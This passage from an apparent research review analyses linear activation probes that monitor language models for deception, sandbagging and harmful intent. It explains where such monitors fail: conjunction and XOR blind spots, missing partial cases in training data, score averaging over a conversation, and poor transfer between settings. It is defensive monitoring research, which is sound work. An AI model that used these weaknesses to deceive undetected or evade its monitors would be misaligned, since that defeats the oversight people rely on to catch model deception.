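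Noise causes more errors as the number of conditions, *k*, grows. The totals above always differ by 2, but the list of *k* equal weights has length √*k*, so the full conjunction and the nearest partial cases are 2/√*k* apart along the probe's direction. With the boundary halfway between them, the probe's margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest case, is 1/√*k*. That is 0.71 for two conditions, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. If the noise along every direction has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe misses 7.9%, 15.9% and 26% of true cases respectively, and raises false alarms at the same rates on cases that lack just one condition.

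### A model with an adjustable interaction

A small model shows what changes when the code is not flat:

activation = *a*·**u** + *b*·**v** + *c*·*ab*·**w** + noise

Here *a* is +1 if harmful intent is present and −1 if it is absent, and *b* encodes deception in the same way. The directions **u**, **v** and **w** are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The product *ab* is +1 when both conditions are present or both are absent, and −1 when exactly one is present, so **w** is an interaction direction, and *c* sets its strength. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

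The model is an illustration. Its round numbers keep the arithmetic simple and do not come from measurements of a language model. Without noise, the four cases have these coordinates:

| Case | Along **u** (harm) | Along **v** (deception) | Along **w** (interaction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1 | 1 | *c* |
| Hospital | 1 | −1 | −*c* |
| Poker | −1 | 1 | −*c* |
| Tax form | −1 | −1 | *c* |

At *c* = 0, the four cases form a flat square. At *c* = 0.5, they form a distorted square like the one in the previous section. At *c* = 1, all four are equally far apart, so the distances between them no longer show which cases share a condition.

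The calculations use the boundary with the largest possible margin, which is a reasonable stand-in for a logistic regression probe. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear boundary can separate the training examples, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to the maximum-margin direction. The convergence is very slow. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weights as growing continually while their direction gradually rotates toward this limit. Real probes usually have a penalty and stop earlier, so they only approximate this solution.

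The boundary here comes from the four noise-free points, and the noise determines how often a case lands on the wrong side of it. Bernardi and colleagues similarly measured cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) by fitting maximum-margin classifiers to mean firing rates and testing them on noisy trials.

For AND, the cases closest to the fraud are hospital and poker. Their midpoint, (0, 0, −*c*), is √(2 + 4*c*²) away from the fraud at (1, 1, *c*), and the margin is half that distance, √(½ + *c*²). Once *c* exceeds about 0.71, the tax case also limits the boundary because it has the same position along **w** as the fraud, and the margin becomes 2*c*/√(1 + 2*c*²).

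XOR is simpler. Only **w** separates the two diagonals, with one pair at +*c* and the other at −*c*, so the margin is *c*.

To test transfer, train a probe for harmful intent on the two cases without deception, hospital and tax. The arrow from tax to hospital is (2, 0, −2*c*), so the probe puts some weight on the interaction direction. In the two deceptive cases, the interaction term has the opposite sign and works against the probe. The margin there is

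(1 − *c*²) / √(1 + *c*²)

The parallelism score, which compares this arrow with the one from poker to fraud, is (1 − *c*²)/(1 + *c*²).

| What the probe reads | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: margin (miss rate) | 0.71 (7.9%) | 0.87 (4.2%) | 1.15 (1.0%) |
| XOR: margin (error rate) | 0 (50%) | 0.5 (15.9%) | 1 (2.3%) |
| Harm, after training on all four cases: margin (error rate) | 1 (2.3%) | 1 (2.3%) | 1 (2.3%) |
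| Harm in deceptive cases, after training only on cases without deception: margin (error rate) | 1 (2.3%) | 0.67 (9.0%) | 0 (50%) |
| Parallelism score | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

### What the interaction gains and costs

A linear probe can read AND from the flat code, but not very well. The miss rates in the table assume a boundary halfway between the fraud and its nearest neighbours, and a monitor with mostly innocent traffic would need a stricter one. If the threshold is set so that only 1% of hospital and poker cases trigger an alarm, the probe misses 31% of frauds at *c* = 0, 13% at *c* = 0.5 and 1.1% at *c* = 1. An interaction direction therefore helps the probe read a conjunction, though it isn't necessary.

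Part of this gain comes from how the model is built, since raising *c* adds signal without removing any. If the activations had to keep the same average size, the AND margins would still increase, but by less, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.94.

The value of *c* matters only when a probe is applied to cases unlike those it was trained on. A probe for harmful intent trained on all four cases works equally well at every value of *c*, because it can put all its weight on **u**. In the cases without deception, **u** and **w** both predict the label perfectly, so a probe trained only on those cases mixes them in the ratio 1 to *c*. The part that depends on **w** fails when deception is present, and at *c* = 1 the two parts cancel, leaving the probe at chance. Developers can avoid this failure by collecting training examples from both settings, but they have to know which settings matter.

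At *c* = 0.5, all the readings in the table are usable, though none of those that depend on *c* is at its best. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, found a similar middle range with a closely related model, a rectangle whose corners are each pushed in a separate random direction. They applied it to 929 neurons from monkeys choosing between two gambles, one on each side of a screen. In four of the five brain regions they recorded, the directions for the value of left and right offers were partly aligned. Their theory predicts that errors in transferring a value code from one side to the other grow with the size of the nonlinear pushes, and that the range in which all errors stay low narrows as the number of features grows.

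Johnston and colleagues were mainly interested in binding, which means keeping track of which value belongs to which side. If a flat code adds up its responses to both offers, a good offer on the left and a poor one on the right give the same total as the reverse. This is the XOR identity again, and it also limits monitors that average a linear score over a conversation. In a flat code, a conversation that is half fraud and half tax advice has the same average activation as one that is half open malware request and half poker. No linear probe on the average can therefore tell them apart, even though only the first contains a passage with both conditions. A monitor that takes the maximum score instead of the average can distinguish them.

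How much transfer suffers in practice depends on how strongly a probe relies on the interaction. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a reason to expect that this reliance is often weak. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, using far fewer hidden units than there were pairs. The hidden layer also made XOR readable, although the network was not trained to compute it. But in a simplified version of the circuit, reading XOR took weights as large as 13 on groups of hidden units, while reading a single input took weights no larger than 4. Training that penalizes large weights will usually favour the single input. In the model above, this corresponds to a small *c*. At *c* = 0.5, for example, reading XOR takes a weight twice as large as reading harmful intent.

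A small interaction can still distort a readout. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed readouts that learn to add two numbers, each represented by its own component of the input. If the input also has components for specific pairs, the readout ties part of each training answer to those components, and that part is missing for new pairs. In one example, where specific pairs made up a fifth of the representation, the readout got every training pair right but gave only two-thirds of the correct sum for new pairs. They called this a memorization leak and found the same shrinkage in image networks trained to add handwritten digits.

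### When harm without deception is missing from training

Every AND figure so far assumes that the probe has seen all four cases. Suppose instead that the developers collect frauds as positive examples and use role-play and ordinary help as negative ones. The training set then has no harm-only cases, such as the open request for hospital malware. The maximum-margin probe for "harmful intent and deception" becomes:

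| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on harm | 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Weight on deception | 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Weight on interaction | 0 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Position of the hospital case | 1 above the boundary | 0.37 above | 0.41 below |
| Hospital cases flagged | 98% | 77% | 21% |

At *c* = 0, the probe detects only harm, so it gives the hospital case the same score as the fraud. At *c* = 0.5, it still mostly detects harm. The hospital case falls below the boundary only when *c* exceeds about 0.71, and even at *c* = 1, noise puts a fifth of such cases above the boundary.

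A probe with equal weights on harm and deception would classify all the training cases correctly and also correctly reject the hospital case. But its margin on the training cases is 0.71, while a probe that uses harm alone has a margin of 1, so training produces the harm-only probe. A difference-of-means probe makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. With equal numbers of poker and tax examples and a threshold halfway between the two means, it flags 67%, 54% and 21% of hospital cases.

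The abstract code does help the probe generalize to an unseen case, but it generalizes the wrong condition. In the three training cases, the labels for "harmful intent and deception" are identical to the labels for "harmful intent": yes for the fraud, no for poker and no for the tax form. The training data therefore can't distinguish the two conditions. Because the flat code represents harm along the same direction with or without deception, a rule based on harm carries over perfectly to the hospital case, and the same probe would work very well as a harm detector.

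The identity from the square shows the arithmetic. Rearranged, it becomes

score(hospital) = score(fraud) + score(tax) − score(poker)

If the probe has learned to give +1 to the fraud and −1 to each of the others, the hospital case scores 1 − 1 + 1 = +1. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved a more general version for inputs with two components. The readouts they studied can learn any labels for the combinations in the training data, but their output for a new combination is always a value for one component plus a value for the other. This holds even when the code represents combinations, because training doesn't give the readout a value for the new one.

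For a single condition, three cases are enough if the code is suitable. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) considered training sets that contain a reference case and, for each concept, one case that differs from the reference only in that concept. Fraud, poker and tax form such a set, with poker as the reference. They proved that the code must be a sum of separate parts at right angles if linear readouts trained on any such set are to classify every concept correctly in every combination and agree with one another. In the model here, that means *c* = 0. In the image models they tested, a sum of one part per concept explained only roughly 40 to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the code. Models closer to this structure were better at recognizing single concepts in new combinations.

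At *c* = 1, the hospital case is equally far from all three training cases, so the probe tends to give it the label that most of them have. Two of the three are negative, so the probe mostly rejects the hospital case without having learned the conjunction. The same probe would have failed if the developers had wanted a harm detector. A stronger interaction therefore doesn't replace the missing examples. Adding hospital cases to the training set cuts the share flagged at *c* = 0 from 98% to 7.9%.

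The missing case matters because it is partial, meaning it meets only one of the two conditions. By symmetry, a training set without poker cases produces a deception detector. In a flat code, a probe can still learn the AND condition without the tax case, because the fraud, hospital and poker cases already determine the boundary. Collecting more ordinary, innocent conversations therefore cannot make up for missing partial cases.

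### Conditions that need an interaction direction

In a flat code, a linear probe cannot read some conditions, however complete the training data are. An act that is harmful in one context and legitimate in another may be one of these conditions, depending on what else the monitor has to cover. Suppose an agent manages a company's customer records, and deleting a record is a violation if a court has ordered the company to preserve it. A linear probe can read this violation because "deletes the record, and a court order applies" is a conjunction.

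Now suppose every record is under either a court order to preserve it or a valid customer request to erase it. Deleting a record under a court order is a violation, and so is keeping one under an erasure request. A monitor for violations therefore has to flag two opposite corners of the square, which is XOR. At *c* = 0 it does no better than chance. At *c* = 0.5 it is wrong 15.9% of the time, even when trained on examples of all four cases.

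Each variable in a flat code always shifts a linear score the same way. If deletion raises the score under a court order, it also raises the score under an erasure request. If a variable should sometimes count toward an alarm and sometimes against it, a linear probe therefore needs an interaction direction to read the condition.

In a flat code, a single linear probe cannot read some conditions even though each variable always counts the same way. Suppose a probe should flag either harmful intent with deception, or a weapons topic with usable instructions. Take two conversations that should trigger it, one for each combination, and two that should not, one with harmful intent and a weapons topic and the other with deception and usable instructions. Each pair of conversations contains all four features exactly once, so in a flat code the two pairs have the same total score. The probe therefore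 cannot put the first two conversations above the threshold and the other two below it. Two separate probes, one for each conjunction, avoid this problem.

Context can also determine which facts matter. Whether to unlock an account might depend on a manager's approval if the account belongs to an employee, and on the owner's consent if it belongs to a customer. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a task of this form, in which a context variable selects which of two features determines the answer. A linear readout of the separate components cannot learn even the training examples. If the representation also encodes combinations of context and feature, a linear readout can in principle solve the task.

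Whether a readout finds that solution depends on the training data. In their hardest version, Lippl and Stachenfeld left out of training every example in which the first feature pointed to the second category and the second feature pointed to the first. The context alone then predicted the answer in two-thirds of the remaining examples. Some readouts relied on this shortcut and got every held-out example wrong, while others, whose codes gave more weight to pairs of components, got every one right. Convolutional networks trained on an image version of the task did better than chance when only some of these examples were left out, and worse than chance when all of them were.

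## The case for training a probe on the exact condition

If the training examples determine which condition a probe learns, an operator could collect examples of the exact condition it wants to detect and train on those. A bank worried about fraud would train on fraudulent deception, and a lab worried about hidden capabilities would train on deliberate underperformance. Natarajan and colleagues recommend this over searching for a universal deception detector.

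If each activation has *d* numbers, a flat boundary can reproduce any labelling of *d* + 1 examples, unless the examples all happen to lie in fewer than *d* dimensions. Activations in Gemma 2 9B, the Google model that Natarajan and colleagues mainly studied, have 3,584 numbers, and nine of their ten test sets have fewer than 600 examples. A linear probe could fit any labels for those nine sets, so the labels might as well describe exactly what the operator wants to catch. But because the probe could fit random labels too, only examples outside the training set can show whether it has found the condition.

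### How instruction pairs train a probe

Real examples of deception are scarce, so researchers often create the condition with an instruction, as in the blue whale example from the first section. Natarajan and colleagues' full procedure has six steps:

1. Take about 200 short factual statements, some true and some false.
2. Insert each statement into a chat twice as the model's own reply, once after a system prompt (the instruction that opens a conversation) asking for honesty and once after a system prompt asking for deception.
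3. Run the model and record the activation at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Rescale each number in the activations to a mean of zero and a standard spread.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from an activation which system prompt came first.
6. Score a new reply by averaging over its tokens, again without the last five.

Both copies of a statement contain the same words, so the probe can't distinguish them by vocabulary and has to rely on whatever effect the instruction has on the activations.

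Natarajan and colleagues interpret this trace as an intention to deceive. It could also reflect an instruction to deceive in the context, which would make it less useful for catching a model that deceives without being told to. The training labels are the same under both readings.

The original version of this probe reportedly caught 96% of deceptive replies in the roleplaying test at a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

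Researchers can aim the probe at a different kind of deception just by rewriting the two prompts. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds from a 1991 book on human performance: white lie, exaggeration, evasion, bluff, concealment, pretense, trick, impersonation, counterfeit, forgery, dishonesty under pressure, backstabbing, false alarm, hoax, partial truth and overt lie. They had a language model write a pair of prompts for each. The deceptive prompt for concealment, for example, is "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context." They also used seven control pairs for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking, and 34 pairs that reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

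### What the choice of instruction changes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompt pair, factual statements, layer and token selection. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The prompt pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

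These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The prompts differed greatly in meaning, while the Gemma probes covered only three layers, so the choice of layer might have had a larger share if the range of layers had been wider. Still, an operator who has chosen a reasonable layer probably gains more from rewriting the prompts than from collecting new facts.

The next experiment compared three ways of choosing a prompt pair on ten test sets. The standard pair, which asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen with 150 examples held out from three of the test sets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the taxonomy pairs separately for each test set raised the mean to 0.797. The gains were very uneven:

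| Test set | Standard pair | Best taxonomy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

In the last row, the standard probe ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe trained on overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

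### Why 0.797 is a ceiling

The mean of 0.797 overstates the performance an operator should expect from a new probe. Natarajan and colleagues ran every taxonomy probe on each test set and reported the best result, so they chose the probe using the test labels. Chance errors also tend to inflate the highest of many scores. One test set had only 54 examples, and at that size an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07.

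They checked how much of the gain was luck by splitting each test set in half, choosing the best probe on one half and ranking all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and finished in the top three 67% of the time, so the differences between probes are partly real. But this check requires labelled examples from the setting the operator wants to monitor.

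A second check tested whether knowing the kind of deception in advance is enough. Natarajan and colleagues generated a new test set for each of the 16 kinds by telling the model either to practise that kind of deception or to avoid it, using instructions worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16 cases. It ranked among the top three probes in eight cases, compared with about three expected by chance.

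These results support choosing a probe by its description, but only under favourable conditions, because an instruction produced the deception in both training and testing. Many of the other probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, where the matching probes scored 0.989 or higher. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a general intention to deceive.

More varied training prompts do not guarantee a better probe either. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the standard probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied prompts, its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.84 to 0.81 across 31 models. They pooled the prompts, so they were not testing a probe matched to one kind of deception.

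### Describing a condition and sampling it

Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe directly on 80% of each test set and tested it on the remaining 20%. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. They had the same linear form as the others and used the same model, so the gap between 0.797 and 0.993 comes mainly from sampling the training data from the setting itself instead of describing the condition in a prompt.

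This is the best evidence for training on the exact condition, but the random split weakens it by putting the same scenarios, formats and phrasing in both the training and test data. A probe can then score well by learning a surface feature that happens to accompany deception in that dataset. The held-out fifth of the 54-example set is also only about 11 replies.

Better-controlled data weaken this objection but don't remove it. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to tell whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each test pair has the same user message and differs only in the final reply, so a probe can't use the topic to tell the two apart. Probes trained on the test distribution still averaged 0.980. However, the replies can contain other cues to the label, and in one of the six sets every negative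 example is a templated refusal.

Matched training data do not always produce near-perfect scores. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on half of each of four test sets and tested them on the other half. The average AUROC was 0.93 for a Mistral model but 0.77 for Gemma 2 27B. So although a linear probe can fit almost any condition on its training examples, how well it performs on new ones depends on the model and the condition.

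### More combinations than examples

A dedicated probe needs its own labelled data, and an operator worried about ten kinds of harm and 16 kinds of deception has 160 pairings to cover. Checkervarty found that, for a single kind of conversation, a probe typically made half of its eventual improvement after 7 to 17 examples. As a rough estimate, at 11 examples each, the 160 pairings would take 1,760 examples to reach that halfway point.

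The total number of examples needed falls if training on one kind also improves the probe on others. For high-stakes conversations, a mixture of four kinds needed about as many examples as one kind alone, but for instruction following, a mixture of six kinds needed about five times as many as one kind. Checkervarty suggests measuring this transfer in advance by training a probe on each kind and testing it on the rest.

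Thousands of examples written by a language model do not fully substitute for real ones. Checkervarty's probes reached 0.99 to 1.00 with real examples of the right kind, but levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 with generated ones, even when more of the same sort were added.

Real examples can be very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran nine models on 477 tasks designed to pressure an agent. Of the deceptive runs they could classify, 343 were falsifications, 69 were concealments and two were equivocations. They trained a probe for each type, adding synthetic dialogues for the two rarer types. But 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in their test were falsifications, so the test gives little evidence about how well the other two probes work.

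### Outside the probe's own setting

A probe that fits one setting closely may fail in the next, as Kramár and colleagues found when they moved probes from short prompts to long ones. Moustafa and colleagues found a more extreme case with a model that denied having hazardous knowledge. Probes trained on other lies scored 0.13 to 0.14, so they ranked the examples almost backwards, while probes trained on that test set scored 0.94 to 0.95. (The second group had an additional advantage, since they read activations after a follow-up question about deception.)

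Natarajan and colleagues reply that operators should not expect one probe to work everywhere. They advise operators to define the kind of deception that worries them, write prompts for it, test the probe on matching scenarios, and consider running several specialised probes together. They accept that a narrow probe will miss deception outside its scope in exchange for fewer false alarms within it.

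This is reasonable advice for a known threat with examples to test on. It offers less protection against deception that nobody has anticipated, and adding more probes can reduce detection. When Zhang and colleagues raised an alarm if any of their three probes crossed its threshold, they caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at a 2% false alarm rate. The falsification probe alone had caught 56.8% of falsifications. The combined test had only two more deceptive runs, so the drop probably occurred because each probe needed a stricter threshold to keep total false alarms at 2%.

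In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite lesson from Natarajan and colleagues' findings, which they cite as a reason to train on richer data. Using 28 families of examples, they found that detection of sabotage in unfamiliar agent tasks was still improving at about 153,000 training examples.

### A probe for "harmful and deceptive"

In the positive examples for the combined condition, someone deceives in order to cause harm. The negative examples are harder to choose. If they are all ordinary, honest conversations, the labels "harmful", "deceptive" and "both" agree on every training example, and nothing in the data favours "both", the label the operator wants.

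Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the correct move are always the same. Jayabahu trained a truth probe on ally trials only, using a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned the game through rewards. On rival trials, where the correct move is the opposite of the true bit, the probe scored 0.006 for truth, so it was detecting the correct move almost perfectly instead. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. It also had about twice as many examples, so the better mix may not explain the whole gain.

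More data of the original kind would not have revealed the problem. In a related test on a Llama model, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

For "harmful and deceptive", the examples that separate the labels are the partial cases, such as the open request for hospital malware and the poker bluff. Without either kind, the maximum-margin probe in the worked example puts both cases exactly on its boundary, whatever the strength of the interaction, so noise decides which ones it flags. An instruction-based version would need four system prompts instead of two:

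| Instruction before the statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Deceive people in order to harm them | Positive |
| Deceive people in a harmless game | Negative |
| Help with something harmful and be open about it | Negative |
| Be honest and helpful | Negative |

The taxonomy of deception describes how someone misleads, not whether they mean harm, so it does not supply these labels. A forged letter can be part of a fraud or a prop in a play. The operator has to label harm separately, and should match the negative examples to the positive ones in topic, format and length so that the probe cannot use these to tell them apart.

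The cyber misuse monitor from Alfano and colleagues is a practical example of this approach. Part of their policy is a conjunction of technique and purpose, because it treats techniques such as network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. Their training data therefore include legitimate uses of the same techniques. A language model labelled passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions, and it left passages with unresolved answers unlabelled. The researchers used more than a million labelled passages for this one area of misuse. Their probe is nonlinear, so its success does not show that a linear probe could learn the same policy.

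Partial cases are as necessary in the test set as in the training set. Suppose one negative in twenty is a partial case, and a probe separates positives perfectly from ordinary conversations but does no better than chance at separating them from partial cases. Its AUROC is still 0.975. An operator can expose this failure by calculating separate AUROCs for the positives against harmless deception, against open harm and against ordinary conversation.

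## The case for probing a few shared directions

A linear probe has enough weights to fit almost any condition, so it can also fit accidental patterns in its training data. For example, a probe trained on a few hundred role-played lies has thousands of weights. Some may end up tracking the word "No" at the start of a reply, or office vocabulary, because these happen to correlate with lying in that dataset. Such cues can stop working in a different setting, such as a stock trader lying in a message to a manager.

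Some researchers therefore restrict the probe to a few directions that they expect to mean the same thing in every setting. This makes the probe somewhat less accurate on data like its training set, but it should transfer better. They assume that deception has an abstract code, in the sense that neuroscientists test with cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP).

### Principal components

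To restrict a probe to a few directions, researchers need a list of candidates, which they usually get from principal component analysis. The activations from a dataset form a cloud of points, and the first principal component is the direction in which that cloud spreads most. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The calculation uses no labels, so a large component may reflect topic, length or tone as easily as deception.

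Keeping 15 components reduces a Llama 3.1 8B activation from 4,096 numbers to 15, one for its position along each component. A probe trained on these numbers has 15 weights. It is still a linear probe on the original activation, but its direction has to be a weighted sum of the 15 components, so any part of the activation at right angles to all of them has no effect on its output.

### Choosing components for deception

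Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained only on the 231 clearly labelled roleplaying replies, computed the components from those replies, and kept the 100 largest. An ordinary probe on the full activations transferred fairly well to insider trading *confirm*, with an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The other two test sets were harder:

| Probe | Insider trading *report* | Sandbagging |
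|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplaying, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplaying, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen with labels from the test set | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test set's own data, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the 100 roleplaying components contain enough information to detect deception in both sets. The ordinary probe does badly because training on roleplaying gives it the wrong direction.

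The third row comes from a greedy search that starts with none of the 100 components and adds one at a time. For each candidate, the search trains a probe on roleplaying and measures the AUROC on labelled examples from the target set, such as sandbagging. It adds the best candidate at each step and stops when no addition raises the AUROC by more than 0.001. On average, it kept 15 components for insider trading *report*, 8 for *confirm* and 14 for sandbagging. The search uses the target labels only to choose components, not to train the probe's weights. Yoo and Skapars measured the final AUROC on a held-out fifth of the target examples.

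They call this result an upper bound on transfer because the search needs labels from the very setting that the probe is supposed to reach unaided. It trains more than a thousand probes and keeps whatever suits the target. An operator watching for an unfamiliar kind of deception has no such labels, and one who has them can train on them directly and do slightly better. The search therefore shows that roleplaying data can produce a good probe for sandbagging, but not how to find that probe in advance. (It is not a strict maximum either, since adding components one at a time can miss a set that only works together.)

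The greedy search also gives little evidence of a single subspace that works for every kind of deception. When Yoo and Skapars ran it on each full target set, five components appeared on two of the three lists and none appeared on all three. Lists of the same lengths drawn at random from 100 components would have about four such overlaps. A shared subspace may still exist, because a greedy search can pick arbitrarily among components that work about equally well.

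*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result for a different condition, whether a model's answer is correct. A small subspace separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but its directions differ from one dataset to another. Training on several datasets together can solve this problem, but it requires labels from each.

### Choosing components without target labels

Yoo and Skapars tried two simple shortcuts, and both failed. They first ranked the components by how heavily a roleplaying probe relied on them. A probe restricted to the top-ranked components transferred about as badly as the ordinary one, so the components the roleplaying probe relied on most did not generalize.

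They then ranked components by how heavily a probe trained on the target data relied on them, and retrained the probe on roleplaying data using only the top-ranked components. This worked for insider trading *report* but did worse than chance on sandbagging. A component can separate lies from honest replies in both settings and still cause errors on the target data if lies score higher on it in one setting and lower in the other, because the probe learns its weights from roleplaying.

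Selecting components by meaning worked better. For each component, a language model read the eight roleplaying examples at either end, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars instructed the model to give lower ratings to directions that reflected surface cues or habits of wording. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One of the 19 distinguishes denying or deflecting from providing details. A typical rejected component mostly reflected an explicit "No", though the roleplaying probe weighted it heavily.

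The 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on insider trading *report*, and 25% on sandbagging. The same set served every target, so it is better evidence for shared directions than the greedy lists. It also beat the 19 largest components by a wide margin on both hard sets, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number. These results come from one model and one training set, and the resulting probe is still poor on sandbagging.

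### Fewer directions, or the right ones?

Yoo and Skapars did not compare their 19 components with random sets of the same size. That comparison matters because any restriction on a probe might help it transfer. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, made it on a related task. Their probes use Gemma 3 4B's activation just before it answers a question to predict whether the answer will be wrong. The team trained the probes on all but one of their question sets and tested them on the one left out.

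| Numbers available to the probe | AUROC, medical questions | AUROC, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,560 | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| 250 largest principal components | 0.641 | 0.778 |
| 250 of the 2,560, chosen at random | 0.677 | 0.788 |
| 250 of the 2,560, chosen by the best of five methods | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| All 2,560, with training in capped steps and an early stop | 0.691 | 0.795 |

Selecting directions at random produced about four-fifths of the best method's gain on medical questions and more than half of it on reading comprehension. Jafar and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the AUROC of the two methods in either case. A gentler training procedure achieved a similar gain without discarding any directions. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from reducing the probe's capacity to fit its training data, not from finding special directions. The penalty on large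 weights chosen for their ordinary probes was also the strongest available, so a stronger one might have helped too.

This weakens the argument for shared directions but doesn't refute it, because predicting wrong answers is a different task from detecting deception, and the choice of components clearly made a difference in Yoo and Skapars' experiment. But an operator whose probe improves with fewer dimensions should try a random reduction and a stronger regularization penalty before concluding that the remaining directions represent deception in general.

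### Persona axes

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, take their directions from the characters a model can play. Their starting view is that a language model infers what sort of speaker would produce a text and then writes as that speaker. If so, a speaker inclined to mislead might produce a similar pattern in the activations whether the subject is a card game or a bank account. They adapted their method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which used activations from many roles to find a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character.

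To build a deception axis, Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions about disclosure in 16 roles. One question was about what to include in a project handover when earlier warnings reflect badly on the writer. Eight roles were deceptive, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator. Seven were honest, such as a whistleblower and an archivist, and one was the default assistant. Each role had two versions of its instructions, so it produced 20 replies. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the activations over each role's replies to get one point per role, subtracted the average of all the points, and computed the principal components.

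The first component placed the deceptive roles at one end and the honest roles at the other, with the default assistant near the honest ones. The calculation uses no labels, but the researchers had picked roles that differ in honesty, so a large honesty component is unsurprising. The deceptive roles mislead mainly by omission, so the axis may represent selective disclosure better than outright falsehood.

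They built a second axis for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Its roles included a flatterer and a yes-man at one end and a critic and a skeptic at the other.

Mahadik and Skapars then took ten datasets, five on deception and five on sycophancy, and reduced every activation to its positions along the first three persona components. A probe on these positions has three weights and a constant. They trained one on each dataset and tested it on both that dataset and the others. Compared with probes on full activations, these probes transferred better between most pairs of different datasets, especially where the ordinary probe had transferred badly. Some did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, as expected, because a probe with so few weights can't fit its training dataset as closely.

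The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Ordinary probes transferred very well within each group but poorly between groups, where the persona components helped most.

The comparison includes two controls. One replaces the persona components with a random subspace, to check whether any drastic reduction in dimension would work as well. The other uses principal components of the training dataset, to check whether the personas add anything to ordinary component analysis. Given Jafar and colleagues' results, the margin over these controls is a better measure of the method than the margin over full activations, but Mahadik and Skapars' written conclusions cover only the margin over full activations. For the separate deception and sycophancy axes, the random control has one dimension, so it is a fair comparison for a probe on one persona component but not on three.

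The test sets are also small, with 22 to 201 examples each. An AUROC of 0.7 on the smallest set has a standard error of about 0.11, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single pairing. Mahadik and Skapars repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B and got broadly similar results. They treat these as secondary evidence because the roles were developed on the smaller model.

Using a persona axis assumes that a model represents a trait in much the same way whichever character displays it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that directions for traits such as assertiveness differed depending on the persona the model had adopted, and that these differences were associated with differences in how well probes worked. Averaging over eight deceptive roles may smooth out some of this variation, but a model playing a ninth role could still encode deception differently.

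### One axis for several kinds of harm

Mahadik and Skapars also combined the two sets of roles into a unified harmful axis, with 13 deceptive or sycophantic roles on one side and 12 honest or non-sycophantic ones on the other. Probes on its components transferred better than ordinary probes between many pairs of datasets, including pairs with one deception dataset and one sycophancy dataset.

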